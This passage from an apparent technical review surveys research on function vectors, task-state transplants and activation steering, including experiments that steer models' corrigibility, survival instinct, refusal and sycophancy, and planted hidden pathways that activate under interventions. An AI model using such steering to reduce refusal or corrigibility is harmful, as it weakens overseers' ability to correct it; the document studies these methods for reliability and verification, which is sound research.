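| Transport | Add the digits, in Java | The change from adding to multiplying |
| Installation | An unspecified function, in Java | The change from unspecified to multiplying |
| Composition | An unspecified function in an unspecified language | The change from unspecified to multiplying, plus the change from unspecified to Java |

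For transport and installation, the researchers also masked the words that named whatever they were changing, so the prompt could not contradict the edit. In one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, some layers keep a running memory that masking doesn't affect. The description would have survived there, so they edited that memory too.

### Results by model

Christensen and colleagues ran the tests on the three models that did best in the screen: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. They added RWKV-7 13B, a recurrent network that carries all earlier input forward in a single state, and used Pythia-6.9B, an older model trained on little code, as a control. A trial counted as a success if the program passed six unit tests for the target task and, if the target included a strategy, used the right one.

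Edits estimated in other languages generally had most of the effect of edits estimated in the recipient's own language. Composing function and language also worked well, even though the prompt specified neither. Composing function, language and strategy at once succeeded much less often. Pythia showed no comparable effect.

Two further experiments show how much the models differ. In the first, a model read one example program, and the researchers copied its whole suffix state into a prompt without an example. They then asked for the same function in another language. The functions were four small algorithms, such as counting the distinct digits in a number. In the second experiment, they estimated a modifier, such as "double the result", and applied it to a recipient that differed from all the donors in function, language and wording.

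| Model | Example pairs that qualified, out of 360 | Successful transplants among those pairs | Successful modifier edits, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 | 71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 | 88 |
| RWKV-7 13B | 307 | 307 | 111 |

The transplants succeeded in at least 93 per cent of qualifying pairs in every model. Adding random noise of matching size instead never succeeded. But a pair qualified only if the model could already write the correct program with the example masked (or, for RWKV, with the example read normally). In the masked runs, the suffix state was already supplying the function, so the transplant changed little besides the prompt. Fewer than half of Qwen's pairs qualified.

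The modifier edits were a harder test and succeeded in 30 to 69 per cent of trials. Random edits and edits for the wrong modifier never produced the target function. In 48 of RWKV's 49 failures, the program visibly included the modifier but did not compute the target function.

Averaging the donors' states, which researchers do to remove the peculiarities of individual prompts, sometimes changed the task. One of the invented algorithms, kanex, sums the digits of a number and then adds how many digits there are. With the state from a single kanex example, Gemma-4-31B wrote a correct program in 42 of 50 trials. With the average of the states from all the qualifying examples, it wrote programs in all ten languages that summed the digits but left out the second step.

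The states between two tasks can also be unusable. When the researchers moved gradually from one function's state to another's in Gemma-4-31B, the model kept writing the first function and then switched abruptly to the second, and fewer of its programs were valid near the switch. This would be a problem for interval analysis, because any interval that contains both functions' states also contains the states between them.

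### What the code experiments leave open

The main tests covered only four functions, all operating on the decimal digits of a whole number. The researchers chose functions that the models could already write with the description masked. They excluded Python as a recipient because the models write it by default. That left nine languages, so each condition had 36 trials, or 72 when strategy was involved. Even 36 successes out of 36 would not rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

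Donor and recipient prompts also described each function in the same words, which Christensen and colleagues think contributed to the high success rates. When they used paraphrases, the edits worked less often, but still most of the time.

The three contributions to the state are not fully separate either. In one case the researchers asked Gemma for a Java program and added a strategy edit from an iterative Haskell program. Gemma wrote valid Java, but it processed the digits as a stream, in a style closer to Haskell's. In another case, a state from an iterative Haskell program led Gemma-4-31B to write a Java function that calls itself, although the model wrote an ordinary loop when the prompt asked for iteration in words. Christensen and colleagues therefore add a correction to the strategy term that depends on the language:

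Z_S ≈ Z_S(s) + δZ_S(s, λ)

The approximation (≈) is accurate enough to predict that an edit will usually work, but a proof would need a bound on the error, and the experiments don't establish one.

The researchers also tested whether the states stored the example program itself, not just an abstract description of the function, by asking for the same function in the same language. With the example in view, all the models usually copied it word for word. After a transplant, the Gemma and Qwen models almost never did, although most of the Gemma programs and just under half of Qwen's were correct. But RWKV reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 cases, as often as it did with the example in view, so its state evidently holds enough to reconstruct the text.

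The same method largely failed on another model, Mistral-Small-3.2. The edits were too weak to override the description when it was visible, and the model could no longer code well when it was masked. Christensen and colleagues note that Mistral might store a reusable representation somewhere other than the suffix.

They also trained small transformers on artificial data, to test whether a model will form reusable states if its training data come from many sources that share a mechanism. In these data, three "functions" generate symbols and eight "languages" determine how the symbols appear. One kind of transformer could attend only to the current position and the seven before it, while the other could attend to the whole sequence. Both kinds came within 0.001 nats (a unit of information) of the lowest possible loss.

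The composition test succeeded in 99 per cent of trials with models that have a short attention window and 9 per cent with models that can always attend to the start of the sequence. A short-window model has to pass information about the task forward because it soon loses access to the start. A model that keeps that access does not have to store the task at the suffix. After the researchers masked the task description, this second kind of model passed only 8 per cent of the time, even when its prompt had specified the correct task. Two models can therefore make equally good predictions while only one has a reusable state where researchers look for it.

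### One task, several representations

A model can learn the same task from examples or from an instruction such as "give the month three months later". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether both produce the same function vector. They adapted Todd and colleagues' procedure to instructions by replacing the shuffled examples with text unrelated to the task, such as random passages or instructions for other tasks.

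In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent on prompts without any examples or instructions. But the vectors for different kinds of prompt came mostly from different attention heads. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads for each kind, only seven were the same in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only four in those with 8 billion.

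Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But Davidson and colleagues found that adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the benefit may come from making a larger change to the model's activations. They also identified heads with one kind of prompt and used those heads' average outputs on the other kind. Heads identified with instructions mostly worked better on examples than heads identified with examples did on instructions. Davidson and colleagues note that they cannot rule out a common representation that function vectors fail to capture.

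The format of the examples also affects a function vector's direction. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For a single concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90. The format survives the averaging and can therefore affect a function vector's direction more than the task does.

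Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. They scored each head by how well the similarity between its outputs on each pair of prompts matched whether the two prompts shared a concept. They then added up the outputs of the top-scoring heads to get what they call a concept vector. In all four models they tested, none of the top five heads for concept vectors was among the top five for function vectors.

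The two kinds of vector had different effects. In one example, a prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a 2 per cent probability. The researchers then added antonym vectors from each format. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
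|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector made the model start a multiple-choice answer because the researchers had computed it by averaging the model's activations on multiple-choice prompts.

Vectors at right angles can still help with the same task, so a vector's direction doesn't determine its effect in a new prompt. Opiełka and colleagues took the outputs of individual attention heads on multiple-choice prompts and inserted them into corrupted open-ended prompts in English. The most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. When they inserted outputs from open-ended prompts into corrupted multiple-choice prompts, the best head raised it by only 0.02.

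These findings are compatible with the code experiments, in which the same edit worked across programming languages. In those experiments, the donor and recipient prompts had the same layout and usually the same wording, and only the task changed. For the month task, a researcher could extract one vector from paired months, another from an instruction and a third from multiple-choice questions. All three might make the model output "May" after "February", but a proof about one would not cover the others.

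Of the two kinds of vector, only function vectors could reliably start a task in a prompt that gave no sign of it. Concept vectors depend less on format, which might make them easier to prove things about, but they had little effect in such prompts and worked mainly by strengthening a task that was already there. A guarantee about transplants would therefore have to deal with function vectors' dependence on format.

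## Does passing the usual tests show that a vector carries the intended operation?

Before trying to prove that a function vector adds three months in every prompt, a researcher needs good reason to think that it adds three months at all. Researchers usually check that the model can do the task from examples, that extractions from two separate sets of prompts give nearly the same vector, and that adding the vector to a run makes right answers more likely. In the paper that contains the February example, some vectors passed all three checks but made the model do a different task from the intended one.

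### Vectors that name a neighbouring month

They used Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, and gave it twelve tasks. Each task was to move a month forward by k places, with k running from 0 to 11. They wanted to know whether the twelve function vectors would lie on a circle, as the model's representations of the months do, but the vectors did not. A circle might have come from the months in the prompts rather than from the tasks, so as a control they also extracted vectors from prompts that used only nine, six or four of the months. Every prompt contained the same number of examples, so prompts with fewer months repeated them more often.

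Vectors extracted from prompts that used only a few months looked at least as good on the usual tests as the others. Vectors extracted from separate halves of these prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.98 when the prompts used the whole year. Even the vectors that turned out worst raised accuracy from 8 to 26 per cent on prompts without examples.

The researchers then read the individual outputs. With the vectors from September to December, the model named a month next to the one in the prompt 95 per cent of the time, whatever value of k the examples had demonstrated. It chose the month before about as often as the month after. Given "February" and the vector for moving three months, the model would therefore tend to produce January or March instead of May.

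The average accuracy had hidden this. Without a vector, the model repeats the month in the prompt, which is right only when k is 0, so it scores 1 out of 12, or 8 per cent. When k is 1 or 11, the right answer is a neighbouring month. A set of vectors that was right only for k = 0, 1 and 11 would score 3 out of 12, or 25 per cent, close to the 26 per cent the researchers measured.

To separate the two tasks, they left out those three values of k and calculated a margin for the rest:

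margin = (share of outputs that are right) − (share of outputs that are neighbouring months)

A margin of +1 means the model always gave the right month, and −1 means it always gave a neighbour.

| Months in the examples | Average number of different months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, on the hardest value of k | Margin with the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
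| Nine | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The margin falls as the prompts become less varied. Yet the only two sets with a positive margin have the lowest accuracy with examples, which is the check on the model's competence. That check tests the model, not the vector, and the task is easier when there are fewer possible months.

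The vectors were not simply storing the example pairs. The margin was exactly −1 on September, October, November and December, where a vector that stored pairs from those months would do best. None of the 672 combinations of layer and strength that the researchers tried gave a positive margin with the faulty vectors. They suggest that a prompt with nine examples but only three different months leaves the task underdetermined, and that "next item" and "previous item" are the closest familiar alternatives. This explanation is at best partial, because a single pair such as March and June already fixes k, and the model did the intended task well from the same prompts, even for months that the examples left out. The information about k must have reached the answer by some route that the averaged attention heads did not capture.

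Computing the margin requires no extra runs, but someone must first think of a rival task to compare against. If a vector always moved four months, its margin against neighbouring months would be near zero, which would reveal a fault without identifying it.

The experiment covers only one model, one family of tasks, and Todd and colleagues' method of building the vectors. Hendel and colleagues' method gave negative margins for every set, including the full year. The good vectors' margin of +0.35 means that at most 68 per cent of the outputs were right, so in this model even the full-year vectors would not support a claim that they always produce the right output.

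Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, designed the test from the start to check rival explanations. The tasks were to name the next, previous or mirror-image item in a cycle of sixteen, written as numbers, letters or binary strings. Shan took the state in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was about to give the number before 3, subtracted the state in which it was about to give the number after 3, and added the difference to a run that asked for the letter after "i". If the difference carries the change of operation, it should move the model from "j" towards "h". Because 3 and "i" are at different positions in the cycle, copying the answer from the number task would not produce "h".

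To pass, the difference had to do better than one taken from the wrong pair of operations and better than 32 random vectors of the same length. It had to do so on two separate datasets, the second of which was held back until the first analysis was complete. Shan tested only 12 of the 36 combinations of prompt wording, notation and operation, because the model did not perform the operations reliably enough in the other 24. Five passed on the first dataset, and one passed on both. The result holds for one model and one prompt wording. It also concerns a shift in probability towards the right letter, which is a weaker outcome than the model giving that letter.

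### Changing an answer and changing a state

A vector could give right answers on every prompt tried and still work only by pushing the output towards particular words. Suppose an edit makes a model output "May" where it would have output "April". The edit may have changed a value that the model goes on to use, or it may only have raised the probability of the word "May". Varying the next step can show which happened. If the model now holds May as its current month, it should answer "April" when told to go back one month and "June" when told to go forward one. There is no reason to expect either answer if the edit only raised the probability of "May".

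In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a test of this kind on a puzzle with eight states. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have been made, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The puzzle's two versions, Q8 and D8 (named after two mathematical groups of eight elements), differ in how the moves update the hidden bit. The researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after every move.

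They then gave the model a correct record of the states so far and edited the residual stream at the token that showed the current hidden bit. The text stayed the same, but the activations now corresponded to the opposite bit. If z is the residual stream at that token, s the true state, and s̃ the same state with its hidden bit flipped, the edit is:

z̃ = z + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the average residual stream in state s, and Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies along 16 chosen directions in the 3,584-dimensional residual stream. Shih and colleagues call this a rank-16 register, by analogy with the slots where a processor stores values.

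The researchers scored only cases where the next move gives different hidden bits when made from s than when made from s̃. The model's prediction agreed with the edited state 80 per cent of the time in Q8 and 91 per cent in D8. Agreement was about 2 per cent for edits of the same rank in random directions or in directions at right angles to the register.

Two controls tested whether the edit had supplied a state or just an answer. In the move-swap control, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model's prediction changed with the move, and the bit that was right for the actual move beat the bit that was right for the other move by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. In the conflicting-continuation control, they inserted a state from a real run in which a different next move had led to the opposite bit. A model that copied that run's answer would have repeated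 its bit, but the tested model gave the right bit for the actual next move 80 per cent of the time in Q8 and 90 per cent in D8.

The same tests gave similar or better results in a second model, Mistral-7B. But they worked only in models that had learned to write out every intermediate state. Models trained on the same moves and final answers, without the intermediate states, stayed at chance, even though researchers could read the hidden bit from their activations at the edited token, where the bit was printed. So a value that researchers can read from a model's activations may not affect what the model does next. The edits were also less reliable when the model wrote its own record. In Q8, only 46 per cent of those records were correct up to the edit, and in those, the next prediction followed the edited state 66 per cent of the time.

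Shih and colleagues also built a function vector for Q8, adapting Todd and colleagues' method. On new examples it produced the intended next state 64 per cent of the time, not far below the register edit, so the two interventions could seem the same from their outputs alone. Inside the model, however, they were quite different. Their cosine similarity was 0.25, and at most 13 per cent of the function vector's squared length lay in the register's directions. These measurements don't rule out the possibility that later layers convert one into the other.

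Outputs can't settle this, because infinitely many vectors fit the same test results. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the layers after an edit are insensitive to many directions, and that adding any of these to a steering vector gives a new vector with an equivalent effect on behaviour. This matters less for a guarantee than for an explanation, because a guarantee about months is a claim about what the model outputs. It would matter to someone who hoped to simplify the proof by assuming that the vector sets a particular internal variable.

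### Steering at natural size

Word tasks have no known rule for updating a state, so Shih and colleagues could not repeat the full test on ordinary function vectors. They instead tested the weaker claim that a function vector recreates the state the model reaches on its own when doing the task. If it does, transplanting that natural state should make the model do the task, and so should adding a function vector no larger than the natural change in state.

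The researchers tested present-to-past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 new prompts for each. Every prompt came in two versions, one with correct examples and one with the answers shuffled. The natural change is the difference between the two runs' states at the final token, after the layer where the researchers insert the vector. For the reference effect, they replaced the final token's state in the shuffled run with the one from the correct run, after that layer and every later layer. The table gives each intervention's effect on the right answer's lead over a wrong one, as a fraction of the reference effect.

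| Intervention in the shuffled run | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state at every remaining layer (reference) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Natural state at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Another task's vector, at the working size | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, at the working size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

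At the strength at which it worked, the function vector was 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. When scaled down to natural size, it had almost no effect, and the natural state itself had almost none either. In Llama the vector's direction still mattered, since other vectors of the same size did not help. In Qwen, a vector for a different task favoured the right past tense slightly more than the past-tense vector did, so measuring only the improvement would have wrongly suggested that the past-tense vector specifically carried its task.

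Two further experiments across four word tasks looked for a lasting task state. In the first, the researchers added the vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a state of its own, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. In the second, they attached the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unedited models mostly followed the swap (93 per cent of the time for Qwen and 70 per cent for Llama), but the vector's effect did not reverse.

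Shih and colleagues tested the size of the vectors on only one task and one layer in each model, and chose both because steering worked well there. The choice of layer may also have biased the comparison against the natural state. The attention heads that supply the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the researchers inserted the vectors after layers 7 and 8. In a natural run, those heads have not yet acted at that point, so the state there may contain little information about the task. By contrast, Hendel and colleagues' one-layer transplants, which used the best layer and a recipient prompt without examples, kept most of the accuracy. Shih and colleagues' experiment does show that a function vector can work without resembling anything the model produces at the place of insertion.

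Transplants can have the same problem even when every part comes from a real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a geometric argument. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both lie inside it, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside. Such a state may never have occurred in training.

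In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that the distance an intervention moves a model from its natural states does not reveal which successes to distrust. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways did nothing on any of the benchmark prompts but could switch on when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. By turning a pathway off and checking whether the answer changed, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on it.

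They then tested how well the distance to the nearest natural states identified the interventions that worked by the wrong mechanism. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For a task of choosing between "he" and "she", the scores ran from 0.21 to 0.46, so these interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the others. No score on either task was above 0.62. Natural size therefore answers the objection that an intervention works only by brute force, but the intervention may still use a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

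Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the model while holding each later MLP unit within the range it shows in natural runs that end in the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual units out of range. When each unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Interval analysis has the same weakness, which is why it cannot show that x − x is always 0. A version of the detector that also took combinations into account did better in some models but remained unreliable.

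Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it happens in unmodified models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 per cent in one setting, a test of subject–verb agreement where Liu and Chen had excluded the directions that normally carry the answer from the search.

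### Judging a state by operations chosen later

The register test needs a task whose update rule is known. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, proposed a way to compare states without knowing the rule. (An API is the set of calls through which one program uses another.) They let a model read the start of a prompt, saved its internal state, and only then chose what to ask, so the state could not contain an answer prepared for that question.

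For a state h and a collection K of possible operations, they recorded the model's whole distribution over outputs y after each operation k:

Σ(h) = { p(y | h, k) : k in K }

Two states count as equivalent if these distributions are close on average across the operations. Suppose one prompt describes a program with A = 4 and B = 7, and another describes a program with A = 4 and B = 9. Asked for A, the model should answer 4 in both cases. After an instruction to copy B into A, it should answer 7 for the first and 9 for the second. Ma and colleagues included many such pairs, with the same current answer but different later ones, so that a method could not succeed by reading off the current answer. They also included prompts that described the same state in different words, which the method should treat as equivalent.

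They then compared four accounts of how the model passes information to later operations: one code shared by all of them, a separate local code for each, a mixture of shared and local codes, and a representation distributed over many components. They scored each account by its description length, which combines how well it predicts the model's responses with how complicated it is. The shared code had the shortest description length in both models studied in detail, with 1.29 against 1.51 for the next best account in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 1.19 against 1.48 in Llama-3-8B. All four accounts reproduced the responses about equally well, so the shared code scored better because it is simpler, and the size of its lead depends on how heavily the score penalises complexity.

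In transplants, the shared code produced the intended change 91 per cent of the time and left 88 per cent of the unrelated information intact. Ma and colleagues also average these two scores with a third, for not copying irrelevant details from the donor. The average was 0.88 for donors from the same family of tasks, 0.78 for donors from another family, and 0.53 for random donors. This average is lenient, so the separate scores are more informative. An edit that changed nothing would still average 0.67, with 0 on the first score and 1 on the other two.

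A method that always favoured the shared code would have produced the same verdict on real models. Ma and colleagues therefore built 16 small transformers, four for each account, and ran the method on them without giving it the correct labels. It identified 14 correctly. Both errors were on networks with local codes, one of which it labelled "shared". One false "shared" verdict among the 12 networks without a shared code is a rate of 8.3 per cent, above the 5 per cent the researchers had set as their tolerance.

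Twelve networks are too few to measure the error rate precisely. With one error in 12, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2 to 38 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would take about 60 networks with no errors. The test networks had six layers and a simple design, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may be easier to classify than mechanisms that form during large-scale training.

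The choice of operations also limits the method. Each family of tasks had 16 operations for finding the code and four new ones for testing it. Two states that match on all 20 may still differ on an untested operation, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The same problem arises with untried prompts.

### Passes and failures

Each of these tests excludes a particular way of being wrong, and only for the prompts and operations that the researchers tried.

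| Test | Explanation that a pass counts against | Explanation that a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The vector raises average accuracy | It has no effect on the task | It performs another task with some of the same answers |
| Right answers outnumber those of a named rival task | It performs that rival task | It performs a rival that nobody thought of |
| Random and wrong-task vectors of the same size do worse | Any large push would do | The push works by a mechanism the model does not normally use |
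| The edit works at natural size | The effect needs an extreme push | As above, since natural size does not ensure a natural mechanism |
| The result changes correctly with the next operation | The edit supplies a fixed answer | The state fails under other operations or prompts |
| Two states match across many later operations | They agree only on the current answer | They differ under an operation outside the collection |

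If a vector passes the tests without carrying the intended operation, the mistake resembles a program analyser missing an error. The tests can also reject a representation that exists, which resembles an analyser failing to prove that correct code is correct. This happens most easily when researchers look for the representation in the wrong place.

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) replaced the state at one token of a Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompt with the average state from another task. The model never switched tasks, whether they replaced the state at the last token of the examples or the first token of the query, at any of the 28 layers. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from the last token of the examples with 100 per cent accuracy. When they replaced the states at all the example answers at once, at layer 8, the model switched tasks in 94 per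 cent of trials for their best pair (writing a word in capitals and repeating it).

The failed single-token tests don't rule out a transplantable representation of the task. They don't even rule out one at a single token, because they left out the final token of the prompt, from which Hendel and colleagues took their task vectors. Replacing many tokens didn't work in general either. The average success rate over 56 pairs of tasks was 17 per cent, and adding a full stop after the capitalised word reduced it to zero. Cheng and Zhang infer that they had mostly moved a template for the form of the answer.

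Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models. They could identify the task a prompt demonstrated from the activations at almost any point in the prompt, but transplanting a vector worked well only from certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before an answer. On two of their 14 simple tasks, which involved counting colours or fruits in a list of three, even a vector from that token recovered less than half of the accuracy that the model reached with 32 examples. They suggest that counting may require the model to keep track of more than it condenses into one token.

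Searching over more layers, positions and combinations of them also creates more chances to find an edit that works for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen tested this with distributed alignment search, a standard method that uses optimisation to find directions along which swapping activations between runs changes the answer. They ran it on the pronoun task in models with planted pathways that drove individual units out of range. In 81 to 100 per cent of the successes it found, the planted pathway supplied more than half of the effect.

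## What does steering aim at, and how reliable is it?

A function vector is meant to make a model perform a particular operation. Most steering instead changes how a model behaves, such as how readily it refuses requests or how honestly it answers. People who steer models usually judge a vector by its average effect.

### Contrastive activation addition

The standard method is contrastive activation addition (CAA). In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used questions with two possible answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. One question about corrigibility, a willingness to let people change the system, is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.

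The researchers ran the model twice on each question, once with the letter of each answer appended. They recorded the residual stream at that letter after a chosen layer, and averaged the differences over N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ comes from the run on question i that ends with the answer showing the behaviour, and aᵢ⁻ from the run that ends with the opposite answer. The two prompts differ only in the final letter, so the subtraction removes most of what the model represents about the question's topic. To steer the model, they added the vector to the residual stream h at the same layer, at every token after the user's prompt:

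h̃ = h + αv

A negative strength α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying every one at strengths of 1 and −1 and picking the one with the largest effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model this was layer 13. They also limited the strength, because large values made the model's writing worse.

The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer showing each behaviour, across 50 questions not used to build the vector.

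| Behaviour | α = −1 | No steering | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The vector worked as intended for the first three behaviours. For sycophancy, adding it and subtracting it both lowered the probability.

### Why an average can be enough

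Steering has the advantages that it takes little compute, can be undone and has measurable effects. Panickssery and colleagues could make a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the smaller model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Steering doesn't change the weights, so an operator who stops adding the vector gets back exactly the original model. The operator can also try several values of the steering strength α, plot the behaviour against α and choose one.

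Steering can add to the effect of a prompt. When instructed to be corrigible, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer a probability of 0.79, and adding the steering vector raised this to 0.93. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering did not significantly lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Suppose a vector raises the probability of refusal by 0.3 on 80 harmful requests and lowers it by 0.2 on 20 others. The average change is +0.2, and an operator who wants the model to refuse more of these requests may reasonably use the vector. But those 20 requests would refute a claim that the vector never makes refusal less likely, so the positive average could not verify that claim as a program analyser would.

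### Inputs that move the wrong way

This example is realistic. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested CAA on 40 datasets with two chat models. They steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on each input, and each time subtracted its score for the other answer from its score for the desired one. They then fitted a line to these differences as the strength increased. The vector works as intended on an input if the slope is positive, and pushes the model towards the other answer if it is negative.

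Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs, and for some behaviours it barely affected the typical input. Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was option A and others when it was option B, although the researchers had balanced the two when building the vectors.

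Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

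Changing the training prompts does not make steering reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of prompt in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and found none clearly best. All seven produced vectors that had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often reversed.

### Predicting which behaviours will steer well

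Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, posted in February 2026, examines the activations used to build a steering vector for signs that it will be unreliable. It covers 36 datasets and one model, Llama 2 7B Chat. One warning sign is that the activation differences, Δᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ for each question i, point in different directions. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each Δᵢ and their mean, v. A value near 1 means that nearly all the differences point in almost the same direction.

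The other warning sign is overlap. Braun projected the activations for both kinds of answer onto the line along which the vector points and measured how well they separate:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²) / 2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the means of the two groups on that line, and s⁺ and s⁻ are their standard deviations. Datasets with higher agreement or a higher d′ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer reversed inputs.

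Braun attributes the reversals to behaviours that don't correspond to a single direction, so no fixed vector suits every input. Too little training data is unlikely to be the main cause, because for most datasets, vectors built from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors built from 500.

These measurements help a practitioner decide which behaviours are worth trying to steer. They are less useful for a guarantee, because they predict how many inputs in a dataset will go wrong but not which ones.

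### A small part of the vector can do much of the damage

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, published in October, looked for the cause inside the vector. They defined a loss L(v), which is low when the steered model gives a high probability to a first token that signals the desired behaviour, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". They then estimated the matrix of second derivatives:

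H = ∇²L(v)

This matrix describes curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the vector changes. Along directions of high curvature, which the researchers call sharp, a small change to the vector can have a large effect that varies between prompts. They correct the vector by subtracting the part that lies along the 15 sharpest directions. That part made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length.

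A CAA vector meant to strengthen refusal instead cut the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 78 per cent to between 36 and 44 per cent, depending on the layer. With the sharp part removed, the vector raised the rate to between 88 and 98 per cent. Corrected vectors did better than the originals in all 25 comparisons on generated text, which covered three models and three behaviours.

Azizi and colleagues also report that steering with the sharp part alone reversed the behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they counted an input as reversed if the steered model preferred an undesired token to the desired one, even if the model already did so without steering. Random directions scored 60 to 86 per cent in most conditions. The measure of refusal is also uncertain, since keyword matching gave a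 refusal rate of 12 per cent for unsteered Mistral-7B, while a language model acting as judge gave 52 per cent.

Even if the explanation is right, the correction doesn't provide a guarantee. The curvature estimate is an average over 12 prompts, and the proven bound is approximate and applies to the average loss, not the loss on each prompt.

### How far a model can be pushed

Steering can also make a model worse at other tasks. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* cites work by Cooper Stickland and colleagues in which steering, in some cases, worsened a model's answers to complex questions as much as halving its pre-training compute would.

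*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) treats steering as a trade-off between changing a behaviour and preserving capabilities. It covers four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, each steered in both directions, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, then looked for the steering strength that changed it most while keeping losses on three general tests within a fixed limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To allow for chance, the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval had to stay within the limit on every test.

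Raj then tested the same settings on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and still met the budget.

| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable strength, out of 56 | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

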